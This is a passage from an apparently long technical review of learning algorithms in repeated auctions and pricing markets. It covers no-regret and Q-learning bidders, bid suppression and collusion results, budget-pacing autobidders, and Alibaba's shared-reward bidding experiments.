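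When every bidder has low external regret, the long-run frequencies of their bids approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid throughout. If they all have low swap regret, the frequencies approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no bidder would gain by replacing any one of its bids with another each time it occurs. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that a platform's revenue from first-price auctions can be as low as 26% of the second-highest value in a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, it is close to the full second-highest value.

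### Three rounds of multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm for keeping external regret low. The bidder gives every possible bid a weight, initially 1, and chooses each bid with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each auction it updates all the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 + η × reward that the bid would have earned).

The learning rate η is a small positive number. Another version multiplies the weight by exp(η × reward), which is nearly the same when η is small. To apply the rule directly, the bidder must know what its other bids would have earned. Variants such as EXP3 estimate these rewards from the bidder's own results.

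Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 0.5 and chooses among five bids. Here η is 0.5, far larger than usual, to make the changes easy to see. A rival bids 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in three successive auctions. In the first, any bid above 0.2 would have won at a price of 0.2 and earned 0.3, so its weight rises by 15%. A bid of 0.2 would have tied and earned 0.15 on average, so its weight rises by 7.5%. In the third, none of the five bids would have won, so all the weights stay the same.

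| Bid | Weight after rival bids 0.2 | Weight after rival bids 0.4 | Weight after rival bids 0.8 | Probability of this bid next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.075 | 1.075 | 1.075 | 19.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.150 | 1.150 | 1.150 | 20.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.150 | 1.179 | 1.179 | 21.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.150 | 1.208 | 1.208 | 21.5% |

If the rival never bids below 0.5 again, these probabilities will never change.

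### A price of 0.27 in the second-price auction

Kolumbus and Nisan ran second-price auctions between two multiplicative-weights bidders with values of 1 and 0.5, neither of which could bid above its value. After a short learning phase, the stronger bidder won almost every auction. It paid 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.50 it would have paid if both had bid their values.

The stronger bidder wins with any bid above 0.5, and its own bid doesn't affect the price. The weights of all these bids therefore grow at the same rate, and the bidder ends up spreading its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1. Lower bids sometimes lose, so their share of the weight shrinks quickly. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the expected number of auctions in which the stronger bidder bids too low stays below a fixed limit, however long the series runs.

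The weaker bidder learns only from those early auctions. Later, all its bids lose and earn nothing, so its weights stop changing, as in the third round of the table. Bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 would average 0.25. Its average is slightly higher, at 0.27, because higher bids did better in the few early auctions it had a chance to win.

The platform loses 0.23 per auction, or 46% of its revenue, and the stronger bidder gains the same amount. Welfare remains 1 because the stronger bidder still wins. The weaker bidder earns nothing whether it bids 0.1 or 0.5, so its low bids benefit only its rival. This is bid suppression, but it would be odd to call it collusion when only one bidder gains.

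The result was similar with other versions of the algorithm. The average price was also 0.27 with the exponential version, and it was 0.26 with "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to each bid's past record and then picks the bid with the best total.

Feng and colleagues proved a result much more favourable to the platform, that mean-based bidders in second-price auctions learn to bid honestly with high probability. However, their bidders begin with a long phase of random bids, and each draws a new value for every auction. The rivals' random bids let every bidder learn the benefits of honest bidding. Because values change, no bidder is always the weaker one, so each keeps entering auctions in which its bid matters. Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the different outcomes to the random phase, but the changing values probably matter too. A platform whose advertisers' values vary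 widely should therefore lose less than 46%. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect a smaller loss with many advertisers, though they doubt that it would be negligible.

### Misreporting a value to one's own program

An advertiser usually enters its value into a program, which then bids on its behalf. The advertiser has no reason to lie about its value in a single second-price auction, but it may have a reason when regret-minimising programs bid against each other in a long series of these auctions.

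Suppose one advertiser values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If both report their values honestly, the first advertiser earns nothing because it always loses. If the first advertiser instead reports a value of 1, its program wins almost every auction at a price of about 0.27, and the advertiser gains about 0.13 each time. The rival loses everything it was earning. Welfare drops from 0.5 to 0.4, because the item now goes to the advertiser who values it less.

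In simulations of 50,000 auctions, the advertiser's profit rose further as its reported value increased. A program with a very high reported value rarely bids below 0.5, even at the start, so the rival's program has fewer chances to learn that higher bids are better.

Kolumbus and Nisan treat the choice of reports as a game between the owners. When one report is very high, the price settles at about half the lower report. An owner therefore profits from exaggerating as long as the other owner's report is below roughly twice the exaggerator's true value. The losing owner earns nothing whatever it reports within that range, so it has no reason to choose one number over another. The platform's revenue depends on that number, so Kolumbus and Nisan decline to predict the revenue.

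Misreporting can also hurt the owners. Kolumbus and Nisan show this in a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021). In their example, two firms use programs to set how much they produce. Each firm has a true unit cost of 1/2 and earns 1/36 if both report honestly. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the rival's program cuts back in response, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive. In equilibrium both firms report 2/5, overproduce and earn only 1/50.

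### Convergence in first-price auctions

With the same values of 1 and 0.5, the multiplicative-weights bidders behaved much more competitively in a first-price auction. The bidder with the higher value won at a price close to 0.5. When both bidders had a value of 1, the price approached 1, though very slowly.

The payment rule probably explains the contrast. A first-price bidder that always wins can save money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. If the rival has been bidding low, the stronger bidder's bid falls far enough for the rival to win by bidding higher, so the rival's program starts learning again. In the second-price auction, the stronger bidder saves nothing by lowering its bid, so the rival never gets the chance to win this way.

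Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for any two mean-based bidders that minimise regret. If the long-run distribution of their bids settles, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays within a few bid steps of the second-highest value. (When the values are equal, the result concerns only the price.) *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends this result to auctions with a reserve price, where the winning bid approaches the higher of the reserve and the second-highest value. Since the outcome is roughly that of a second-price auction with honest bids, the bidders' owners have no lasting reason to misreport their values to their programs.

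The theorem assumes that the bids settle. Deng and colleagues studied a model in which each bidder has a fixed whole-number value and bids a whole number below it. They found that whether the bids settle depends on how many bidders share the highest value, v.

Three or more such bidders almost surely all end up bidding v − 1. Bids of 0 do badly against a bid of 1, so the bidders abandon them. Once nobody bids 0, bids of 1 do badly against 2, and the process continues upwards. With two such bidders, the process can stop one step earlier, with both bidding v − 2. In 1,000 simulations with v = 4, a learner that usually picked the bid with the best record but occasionally picked at random settled on 2 in 868 runs and on 3 in the other 132. Multiplicative weights settled on 3 every time.

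When only one bidder has the highest value, the bids may never settle, but this need not cost the platform much revenue. Deng and colleagues construct an example with values of 10, 7 and 7, in which the weaker bidders keep switching between 6 and 1. The strongest always bids 7, so revenue doesn't suffer. In simulations with values of 8 and 6, one algorithm made the stronger bidder alternate between 5 and 6, which also costs the platform little.

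Slow convergence could be a bigger problem. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, give a time limit for bidders with low swap regret. If the possible bids run from 0 to 1 in k equal steps, average revenue is at least

v₂ − 3/k − (a constant) × εk²,

where v₂ is the second-highest value and ε is the average swap regret. With the best general-purpose algorithm, the number of auctions needed to bring revenue within about 3/k + ε of v₂ grows like k⁵/ε². For bids in steps of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, this comes to a trillion auctions if we ignore constants, or more than a century at 25 million a day. The bound is a worst case, however. In simulations with k = 10, revenue came within 0.1 of v₂ far sooner than the bound requires. Finer steps raised the eventual revenue but slowed the learning.

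Q-learning bidders without memory pay far less in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, so a platform can't assume that the first-price format will earn it more. The two sets of experiments also use different values, so their results can't be used to rank the formats. Which format earns more depends on how the bidders learn and how far apart their values are.

### Two advertising slots

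The first-price result also depends on the auction selling only one item. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. Both advertisers value a click at 1, so the two slots together are worth 1.5.

The multiplicative-weights programs raise their bids together in small steps. Once the bids reach about half the value of a click, it becomes better to bid 0 and take the lower slot for free. The bids then fall, and the climb begins again. This cycle earns the advertisers slightly more than the one-round equilibrium does, but the owners can gain much more by manipulating the reports.

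| Two slots, two advertisers with equal values | First advertiser | Second advertiser | Platform | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Learning programs, honest reports | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Learning programs, strategic reports | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 11% |

In the last row, the first advertiser reports the highest value it can and the second reports about 0.54. The second advertiser's program then bids 0 most of the time, so it gets the cheap lower slot, and the first advertiser's program wins the upper slot at a modest price. The figures come from formulas that fit the simulations well, although Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the programs must behave this way.

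The platform pays for nearly all of the first advertiser's gain. The second advertiser does slightly worse than with honest reports. Each would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

### Learners that avoid dominated strategies

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, reuse the market where Calvano and colleagues found high prices among Q-learning sellers. They replaced the Q-learners with multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, and over a million simulated periods prices fell to the competitive level. They then looked for the weakest property that would guarantee competitive prices.

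Let δ be a small share, such as 1%. An action is δ-empirically dominated if some alternative would have done strictly better in at least a share 1 − δ of the rounds so far. For example, if a price of 1.80 would have earned more than 1.90 in 99 of 100 periods, then 1.90 is dominated at δ = 1%. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the learner eventually uses δ-empirically dominated actions in at most a share ε of all rounds. This must hold whatever its rivals do.

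Avoiding domination is a weaker requirement than being mean-based. A mean-based learner must give up any action that has done clearly worse on average than another, while a domination-avoiding learner must give up only actions that have nearly always done worse than one particular alternative.

The main theorem concerns strictly dominated strategies, those for which a single alternative earns more against everything the rivals might do. After we remove all such strategies from a game, others may become dominated in what remains, and we can remove those too. Nisan and Zerah prove that when domination-avoiding learners play any finite game against each other, the share of rounds in which they use a strategy removed in this way approaches zero. Once the learners have nearly stopped using the first group of strategies, each strategy in the next group earns less than some alternative in almost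 every round, so they abandon that group too.

In the pricing market, the highest price earns less than the next one down, whatever the rival charges within the permitted range. Once the highest price is ruled out, the same argument rules out the next one, and so on until prices are close to the competitive level. A similar argument rules out prices that are too low, leaving only those within two steps of the one-round equilibrium.

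The class of domination-avoiding learners is large:

- It contains all mean-based learners, including multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, follow the perturbed leader and EXP3.
- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time also qualifies. It is not mean-based in its usual form, because early rewards keep more influence than recent ones.
- All learners with low swap regret qualify.
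- So do learners that run a separate copy of such an algorithm for each of a limited number of situations.

### High prices with low external regret

Low external regret is not enough to qualify. Nisan and Zerah prove this with a market in which two sellers have zero costs and customers always buy from one of them, whatever the price. The competitive price is 2, but for any higher price, some pair of sellers with low external regret can keep prices at or above it.

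The construction combines a high price with an occasional, much higher one. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten periods out of eleven and 30 in the other. They split the customers evenly, so each seller earns 1.5 per unit of demand when the price is 3 and 15 when it is 30. Each seller averages 2.73, compared with 1 at the competitive price.

A fixed price slightly below 3 would win extra customers in ordinary periods but miss the large profit in the exceptional one, earning less than 1.7 on average. The best fixed price is about 27. It wins most of the customers when the rival charges 30 but sells almost nothing the rest of the time, and averages 2.34. No fixed price beats what the sellers already earn, so they have no external regret.

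Measuring swap regret would reveal the arrangement, because each seller could lower its price to about 27 only in the periods when it now charges 30, and earn about 26 in those periods instead of 15. The proof shows that some regret-minimising sellers can collude, not that common algorithms will. In the simulations, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader did not collude.

### Foresight as a route to collusion

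Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers could keep prices high. Nisan and Zerah attribute the difference between these sellers and domination-avoiding learners to the future rewards that Q-learning takes into account. The sellers also remembered the last round's prices, but memory alone does not distinguish them, because a domination-avoiding learner can have a memory too if it runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each situation it remembers.

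A Q-learning seller can learn that undercutting its rival raises its profit now but leads to a period of low prices. It may then keep its price high, accepting a smaller profit today to protect later profits. A bidder could make the same trade-off in the first-price example from the opening section. A domination-avoiding learner cannot do so for long if the alternative would have earned more in almost every round, because its rule compares rewards one round at a time.

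This shows how foresight makes collusion possible, but not that it caused the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggests that it did not, since many sellers there had missed deviations that would have raised their profits even in the long run. Foresight of a rival's reaction also cannot explain the low bids of Q-learning bidders without memory.

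### Strict domination in auctions

Nisan and Zerah apply their theorem only to price competition, and it is much less informative about auctions. In their pricing market, every seller attracts some customers at any price, so one price can earn more than another whatever a rival charges. In an auction, all losing bids earn nothing, so two bids tie whenever both lose. Under both the theorem and the definition of the learner, one action does not dominate another if the two ever tie.

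That is why the price of 0.27 in the second-price auction does not contradict the theorem, even though multiplicative weights is a domination-avoiding algorithm. For the weaker bidder, a bid of 0.1 never earns more than an honest bid of 0.5 and sometimes earns less, but it is only weakly dominated because both bids earn the same whenever the rival bids above 0.5. With values of 1 and 0.5 and bids starting at 0, the theorem eliminates only the stronger bidder's bid of 0.

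The theorem is not much more helpful in first-price auctions. With the same values and bids in steps of 0.01, it rules out bids above 0.51 by the stronger bidder, because 0.51 always wins and costs less. This limits how high the price can go, but not how low. When both values are 1 and the bids run from 0.05 to 0.95, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, the theorem eliminates no bids. Only a bid of 0.95 earns anything against a rival bid of 0.95, so no other bid could dominate an alternative, but 0.95 earns less than the others against a low rival bid. Usually bidding 0.10 and occasionally bidding 0.95 would earn more than always bidding 0.05, whatever the rival bid, but the theorem covers only domination by a single bid.

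The four-bid pattern from the start of this section even satisfies domination avoidance. Each of its bids did at least as well as any given alternative in at least a quarter of the auctions, so none is empirically dominated when δ is small. Two domination-avoiding bidders could therefore follow the pattern indefinitely and pay an average of 0.46 for an item that both value at 1. To rule this out, a platform would need bidders with low swap regret, or mean-based bidders in one of the cases where Deng and colleagues prove convergence.

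## Advertising bidders with budgets and return targets

Advertisers usually set a campaign budget or a target return on spending and let a program called an autobidder choose the bids. They seldom ask it to maximise the profit on each view of an advertisement. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that autobidders handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Q-learning and regret-minimising bidders pay the platform very different amounts under the same rules, so neither family can be safely used to predict what autobidders will pay.

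### One multiplier for every bid

A typical autobidder keeps a single number, whereas a Q-learning bidder keeps an estimate for every possible bid. The autobidder uses this number to scale the advertiser's value for each view up or down, which keeps spending on target. This is called pacing. The autobidder never tests whether a lower bid would earn more.

In a second-price auction, a bidding program can account for its budget with one number, μ, the surplus that the last unit of the campaign's budget could earn elsewhere. A view worth v at a price of p is a good purchase only if v − p is at least μp, which means that p is at most v/(1 + μ). Bidding v/(1 + μ) wins exactly these views, because the bid does not affect the price. If the program has money to spare, μ is zero and it bids the full value.

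The program does not know the right μ in advance, so it corrects μ after every auction:

new μ = old μ × exp(α × (payment − budget per auction)).

Suppose a campaign has 5,000 to spend over 10,000 auctions, or 0.50 per auction, with α = 0.01 and μ = 1. The program bids half of each value, or 1 for a view worth 2. If it wins and pays 0.90, μ rises to 1.004 and its next bid for such a view is 0.998. If it loses, μ falls to 0.995 and its next bid is 1.0025. A tight budget therefore pushes bids well below values without cooperation between bidders.

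Other autobidders are value-maximisers. They try to win as much value as possible and give no weight to leftover money, but the total value must be at least a required multiple of what they spend. If that multiple is 1, a value-maximiser has reason to bid above value. For example, after buying a view worth 10 for 4, it can buy another view worth 10 for 15 and still meet the target, because it has spent 19 in total for a value of 20.

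### Budgets, rivals and the payment rule

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) tested Q-learners, contextual bandits and pacing programs in similar sets of experiments. Most factors had two settings, such as two or four bidders. The runs combined the settings in a balanced way, so the difference between the average results at a factor's two settings isolates its effect. The first experiment varied ten factors over 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions each. Four factors described the market: the payment rule, the number of bidders, the reserve price and whether bidders saw the previous winning bid. The other six configured the Q-learning program.

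Every item was worth 1 to every bidder in that experiment, but in later experiments values changed from auction to auction. Each learning bidder's value came from a private signal and, in some runs, also depended on its rivals' signals.

A contextual bandit uses such a signal to predict the immediate reward of each bid and ignores later rewards. Rawat tested two kinds, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. LinUCB adds a bonus to a bid's predicted reward when the prediction is uncertain. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each bid's reward from its current probability distribution and picks the bid with the highest estimate.

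The pacing programs also came in two kinds. One used the rule for μ given above. The other was a feedback controller that compared total spending with the plan and raised or lowered a multiplier on the value accordingly.

| Bidders | Largest single effect on revenue | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, all values 1 | Four bidders instead of two: +21% | 0.819 | 0.813 | +1% |
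| Q-learning, changing values | Four bidders instead of two: +24% | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11% |
| LinUCB | Four bidders instead of two: +57% | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19% |
| Thompson sampling | Four bidders instead of two: +21% | 0.486 | 0.532 | −9% |
| Pacing with μ | Budgets four times as large: +94% | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9% |
| Pacing with a feedback controller | Budgets four times as large: +72% | 4,109 | 3,193 | +29% |

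Revenue is per auction in the first four rows and per 1,000 auctions in the last two.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's large revenue gap between second-price and first-price auctions (0.95 against 0.24) does not hold in general, even for Q-learners with a fixed value of 1. Their experiment used two patient bidders that explored very little, an extreme case within the range of settings that Rawat covered. Rawat's Q-learners began by choosing entirely at random and made tens of thousands of exploratory choices. A small gap in the same direction remains among patient learners. Rawat's coefficients imply that first-price auctions earned about 0.04 less than second-price auctions at a discount factor of 0.95, and about 0.05 more when the learners ignored the future.

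Rawat concludes that market structure matters far more than the algorithm's settings. That holds for most settings, but raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 cut Q-learning revenue by 11%.

Information had no consistent effect on revenue. Showing bidders the previous winning bid raised revenue by about 4% when all values were 1, but lowered it by about 22% when values changed. Revenue was also lower when learners updated all their entries at once than when they updated one at a time, and this held for first-price auctions alone. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite. Heavy exploration may already have corrected the outdated entries that updating all of them at once would fix. Either way, a platform should not assume that giving bidders more information will raise its revenue.

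Budgets affect revenue partly because a platform can't collect more than its bidders have to spend, and the tight budgets covered only a quarter of the expected value of all the items. Relaxing budgets would help revenue most, as Rawat says, but the advertisers set them.

The reversal in the last two rows matters more to a platform choosing a format. Rawat treats the programs as black boxes and doesn't explain the reversal, but the bidding rules may explain it. A pacing program lowers its bids only to slow its spending. If its budget is ample, μ falls towards zero and the program bids its full value, which is sensible in a second-price auction but leaves no profit in a first-price auction.

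The results fit this explanation. Among programs that count money saved as a gain, the first-price rule brought in about 730 more per 1,000 auctions. Among value-maximisers, which try to use up their budgets under either rule, the choice of rule made almost no difference. With the feedback controller, the first-price rule brought in about 1,700 more per 1,000 auctions when budgets were loose, but only about 130 more when they were tight.

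The extra revenue is thus largely a transfer from advertisers whose software does not look for a cheaper winning bid. It would shrink if they bought better software, so a platform that switches to first-price auctions because of these figures is assuming that they will keep the software they have.

### Low revenue without collusion

Some advertising exchanges reported losses after they moved from second-price to first-price auctions. One possible explanation is that bidding programs learned to keep their bids low. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2026) proposes another, which is that the programs maximise return on investment because advertisers judge the firms that bid for them by it. In the paper's model, each program maximises the expected value of (v − p)/p, where v is the value of the ad slot, p is the price paid, and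 a lost auction counts as zero.

In a second-price auction, a bidder that maximises its return (profit divided by price) still does best by bidding its true value, because its bid does not change the price it pays when it wins, and any purchase below value brings a positive return. In a first-price auction, it bids less than a profit-maximiser would. If a view is worth 1, halving the price from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the profit from 0.50 to 0.75 but triples the return from 1 to 3.

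For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of r, the equilibrium bid is

b = v/(1 + ln(v/r)).

With a reserve of 0.05, a return-maximiser with a value of 1 bids 0.25, whereas a profit-maximiser would bid 0.50. The formulas give average revenue of about 0.18 in the first-price auction, 45% less than the 0.34 in the second-price auction. With five bidders the loss is only about 6%, because a return-maximiser with a value of 1 then bids 0.75, close to the profit-maximiser's 0.80. Bichler and colleagues prove that return-maximisers also bid less than profit-maximisers under other smooth value distributions.

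An equilibrium can look like a perfect cartel. When two return-maximisers can bid only in steps of 0.05, it is an equilibrium for both to bid the reserve price of 0.05, whatever the item is worth.

To test whether learners reach these equilibria, Bichler and colleagues simulated three return-maximisers with three standard bandit algorithms. Each program ran a separate learner for each of 21 possible values and had access only to its own results. Over 10 million auctions, bids and revenue moved close to the equilibrium computed by a separate numerical method, even when the bidders used different algorithms. Bids were not systematically below that equilibrium, yet first-price revenue was clearly lower. A platform therefore can't infer collusion from low revenue without also knowing what the bidders are trying to maximise.

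The objective is open to question because it averages the returns of single purchases. A view worth 0.20 bought at 0.05 counts three times as much as a view worth 1 bought at 0.50, although the second earns more than three times the profit. A firm that must spend a whole campaign budget would not bid this way. Value-maximisers, which treat the return as a limit rather than the goal, bid above their values. "Return on investment" can therefore raise or lower bids, and Bichler and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot observe which objective real bidding firms use.

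In an earlier version of the work, posted in 2024, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner also reran the original Q-learning experiment. First-price bids were again low with the original settings. The low bids mostly disappeared when the discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.99, and bids reached the equilibrium when the Q-tables started at zero and exploration stayed constant. A Q-learner facing a regret-minimising rival also reached the equilibrium, though slowly. Only a few pairings with other simple algorithms kept prices low.

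The 2024 version concluded from this that collusion is the exception. The 2026 version simulates a market that never changes, and it states that its results do not imply that collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets. This more cautious reading is better because the reruns, although they show how fragile one result is, leave out budgets, changing competition and the proprietary programs that firms use.

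### What pacing programs cannot all achieve

Advertisers also want to know whether their campaign did about as well as it could have. A fair measure of regret for a bidder with a budget compares its result with the best set of purchases it could have afforded in hindsight, given the rivals' bids. Researchers have proved that this regret becomes negligible per auction for a single pacing program in a stable market.

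Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, prove that the guarantee cannot extend to everyone at once. In their setting, n bidders meet in T second-price auctions. Fresh values arrive each round from a fixed distribution, and each bidder picks its multiplier before it sees its value. The bidders either maximise profit within a budget or maximise value subject to a required return. For any efficient bidding method there is some market in which at least one bidder has a large regret or breaks its limit by a large amount. "Large" means that the expected shortfall exceeds

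T/(C n^ε),

where C is a constant and ε can be as small as one likes. With ε at 0.01 and 1,000 bidders, n^ε is only about 1.07, so the loss per auction barely shrinks as the market grows.

The proof starts from the cost of an unsteady multiplier. Suppose a campaign with a budget of 12 runs for two days, and each day offers three views worth 10 each, at prices of 2, 4 and 6. A steady bid of 5 buys the two cheaper views on both days, for a total surplus of 28. A bidder that starts too high buys all three on the first day, has nothing left for the second and ends with 18. One exchange rate between money and value should apply to the whole campaign, so departures from it waste money even if the rivals' bids keep moving. In suitably smooth markets,

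regret ≥ (σ/2) × Σ_t (μ_t − average μ)² + μ* × unspent budget − the value of at most one item,

where μ* is the best fixed μ in hindsight and σ measures how strongly wrong multipliers hurt.

If every bidder had low regret and kept to its budget, all the multipliers would therefore have to be nearly constant. Yang and colleagues show how to extract from such a history an approximate pacing equilibrium, in which each bidder's fixed multiplier suits its budget given all the others. But computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, Nash equilibrium among them, and nobody knows an efficient general method for the hardest of them. Bidders who all achieved low regret quickly would have found one. (The theorem assumes that no such method exists.)

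Failures occur in small markets too. Yang and colleagues simulated a market with three kinds of item and three bidders. Bidder 1 values the first kind at about two thirds and the second at one third; bidder 2 has the same values for the second and third kinds, and bidder 3 for the third and first. The bidder with the high value wins each item, at a price set by the bidder with the low value. When bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and has to bid less. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which raises bidder 1's costs and forces it to lower its multiplier again. The multipliers cycled in this way under several common pacing rules, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

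Many advertisers use bidding software that the platform itself provides. Even if the platform sets all the multipliers together, it cannot guarantee every advertiser a nearly optimal campaign in every market, because the theorem also covers this case. It can track how much the multipliers fluctuate, which Yang and colleagues suggest as a simple warning sign of regret.

The result describes a worst case in second-price auctions and doesn't show that typical advertisers do badly. According to Rawat's review of earlier theory, pacing equilibria in first-price auctions are unique and can be computed with a standard optimisation method. This removes the obstacle that the proof relies on, but it doesn't show that learning bidders will reach the equilibrium.

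Guarantees are easier to obtain for the group than for individual bidders. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues measure liquid welfare, which counts the value each bidder wins only up to its budget. In first-price auctions with return targets, they prove that the highest possible liquid welfare is at most 2.18 times what the bidders reach in equilibrium, and at most twice if all are value-maximisers. The bound extends to the coarse correlated equilibria that regret-minimising bidders approach. However, guaranteeing the group about half the possible value does little to limit how unevenly the bidders divide it, so an individual advertiser may still lose heavily.

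### Value-maximisers that bid as a group

Advertisers that hand their bidding to the same agency can avoid competing with each other. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, study a simple scheme for doing so in second-price auctions. In each round only the group member with the highest value bids, and the other members bid zero. The model also fits a large retailer with several campaigns of its own. Each program scales its value by

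1 + 1/λ,

and lowers λ after a profitable purchase, so a surplus makes it bid more.

The members do not have to learn this arrangement, because a central planner compares their values and lets only one of them bid. If the members are separate companies, this is explicit coordination rather than tacit collusion.

Suppose two members value a view at 10 and 8, and the best outside bid is 5. If they bid independently, each at 1.5 times its value, they bid 15 and 12, and the winner pays 12 for a view it values at 10. If the second member stays out, the winner pays 5, so the platform loses 7 to the winner. A value-maximiser uses this surplus to bid higher later rather than keeping it, and some of the views it then wins would have gone to outsiders.

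Guan and colleagues prove that coordination raises every member's surplus when the members have similar values and are strong enough relative to the outside bids. With a standard family of pacing rules, the members' total value in the long run is at least as high as without coordination, even if they are not that strong. If their values follow different distributions, the proofs cover only the group's total, so some members may lose.

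The theorems concern the group's members, and the model assumes that outside bids don't respond to the group. But one of its examples can be used to estimate what happens to everyone else. Four members and one outsider have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outsider bids its true value. The highest member value averages 0.8 and the outside bid averages 0.5, so the group can win every auction and still meet its target. Its multipliers therefore keep rising until it wins every auction. The table gives per-auction averages calculated from these assumptions.

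| | Four members together | Outsider | Platform | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five bid honestly | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Members coordinate, long run | 0.300 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The group gains 0.167, but the platform loses the same amount and the outsider loses all its surplus. Welfare falls because the group also wins items that the outsider values more than any group member does. Measuring the platform's loss against honest bidding may understate it, because value-maximisers that bid independently would overbid and pay at least as much as the first row shows.

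The platform could recover its loss by setting a reserve price. With a reserve of 0.7, this group would still buy every item, because its average payment of 0.745 would stay below its average value of 0.8. The platform would then earn more than it would from honest bidding, if it knew the values well enough to choose the reserve. The outsider would still win nothing.

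## Advertising bidders that share part of their reward

The bidding group in the previous section needed a planner to decide which member would bid. A platform that supplies its advertisers' bidding software can act less directly, by changing what each program is rewarded for. Researchers at Alibaba, which owns the Chinese marketplace Taobao, have tried this since 2018. They trained bidders on individual results, on the combined results of all bidders, and on mixtures of the two, in variants of the second-price auction.

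Most of these programs are value-maximisers with a budget limit rather than a required return, so money matters only because a campaign must stop when its budget runs out. This strongly affects how the platform fares when bidders share a reward.

### A thousand advertisers in search auctions

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, built bidders for 1,000 large advertisements that together took part in about 100 million search auctions a day. Once an hour, each program looks at its remaining budget and the past hour's clicks, costs and sales, and picks one of 100 levels for a number α. During the next hour it bids

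bid = α × predicted conversion rate,

where the conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a purchase. With α at 50, a click with a 2% chance of a purchase gets a bid of 1, and one with a 4% chance gets a bid of 2.

The hourly step makes the learning more reliable, because patterns in single auctions change from day to day while hourly totals stay similar. In an offline test on ten advertisements, a program that learned auction by auction raised sales per unit of advertising cost by 250% on the day it trained on, but lowered the ratio by 10% on the next day. The hourly program raised it by 120% on the training day and 99% on the next.

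When only one bidding program learns, it profits because its rivals don't adapt. It can bid more when shoppers are ready to buy and save its budget the rest of the time. When a thousand programs learn to do this, they compete for the same good hours and promising clicks. Zhao and colleagues expected this competition to lower the advertisers' combined results, so they rewarded each program for the total sales of all the advertisers as well as its own.

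Suppose a click is worth 5 in sales to one advertiser and 8 to another. If the two parts of the reward count equally, the first advertiser's program gets 5 + 5 = 10 for winning and 0 + 8 = 8 for letting the other win, so it still does better by winning. Leaving budgets aside, it does better by letting a rival win only when the click is worth more than twice as much to the rival. This reward therefore reduces competition but doesn't eliminate it.

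The live test of the 1,000 advertisements ran on 5 February 2018. The table compares the learners with ordinary fixed bids for each keyword. It also includes a separate live test of ten advertisements that shared no keywords and so did not compete with each other.

| | Sales per unit of advertising cost | Conversion rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate advertisements, own reward | +35.0% | +23.1% | −5.2% |
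| 1,000 advertisements, own reward | +6.3% | +3.1% | −3.4% |
| 1,000 advertisements, own reward plus total | +13.0% | +12.6% | −0.7% |

Higher prices explain little of this. Clicks cost slightly less with selfish learners than with sharing ones. Selfish learners mainly lost the advantage of finding better clicks, and the shared reward restored part of it by sending clicks to advertisements that were more likely to make a sale. That is a real saving of waste and owes nothing to cheaper clicks. (The ten advertisements are a different sample, so the first row is only a rough guide.)

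It is less clear whether the platform benefits. In the offline test, the advertisers spent about the same under every method, so the platform's income from them hardly changed. For the live test, Zhao and colleagues give no revenue figure and no results for the other advertisers in the same auctions, who may have lost sales to the thousand advertisers.

### Competing and shared rewards in display advertising

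Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, compared purely selfish rewards with a fully shared one. They replayed three hours of auctions from the Taobao app in a simulator. Almost 300,000 merchants were too many to have a learning program each, so they grouped the merchants by sales into three clusters and trained one program per cluster. Every hour, each program raised or lowered its merchants' manual bids by up to 90%, with a finer adjustment for each shopper's predicted conversion rate. Each merchant's budget was a third of what manual bidding would have cost without a budget limit.

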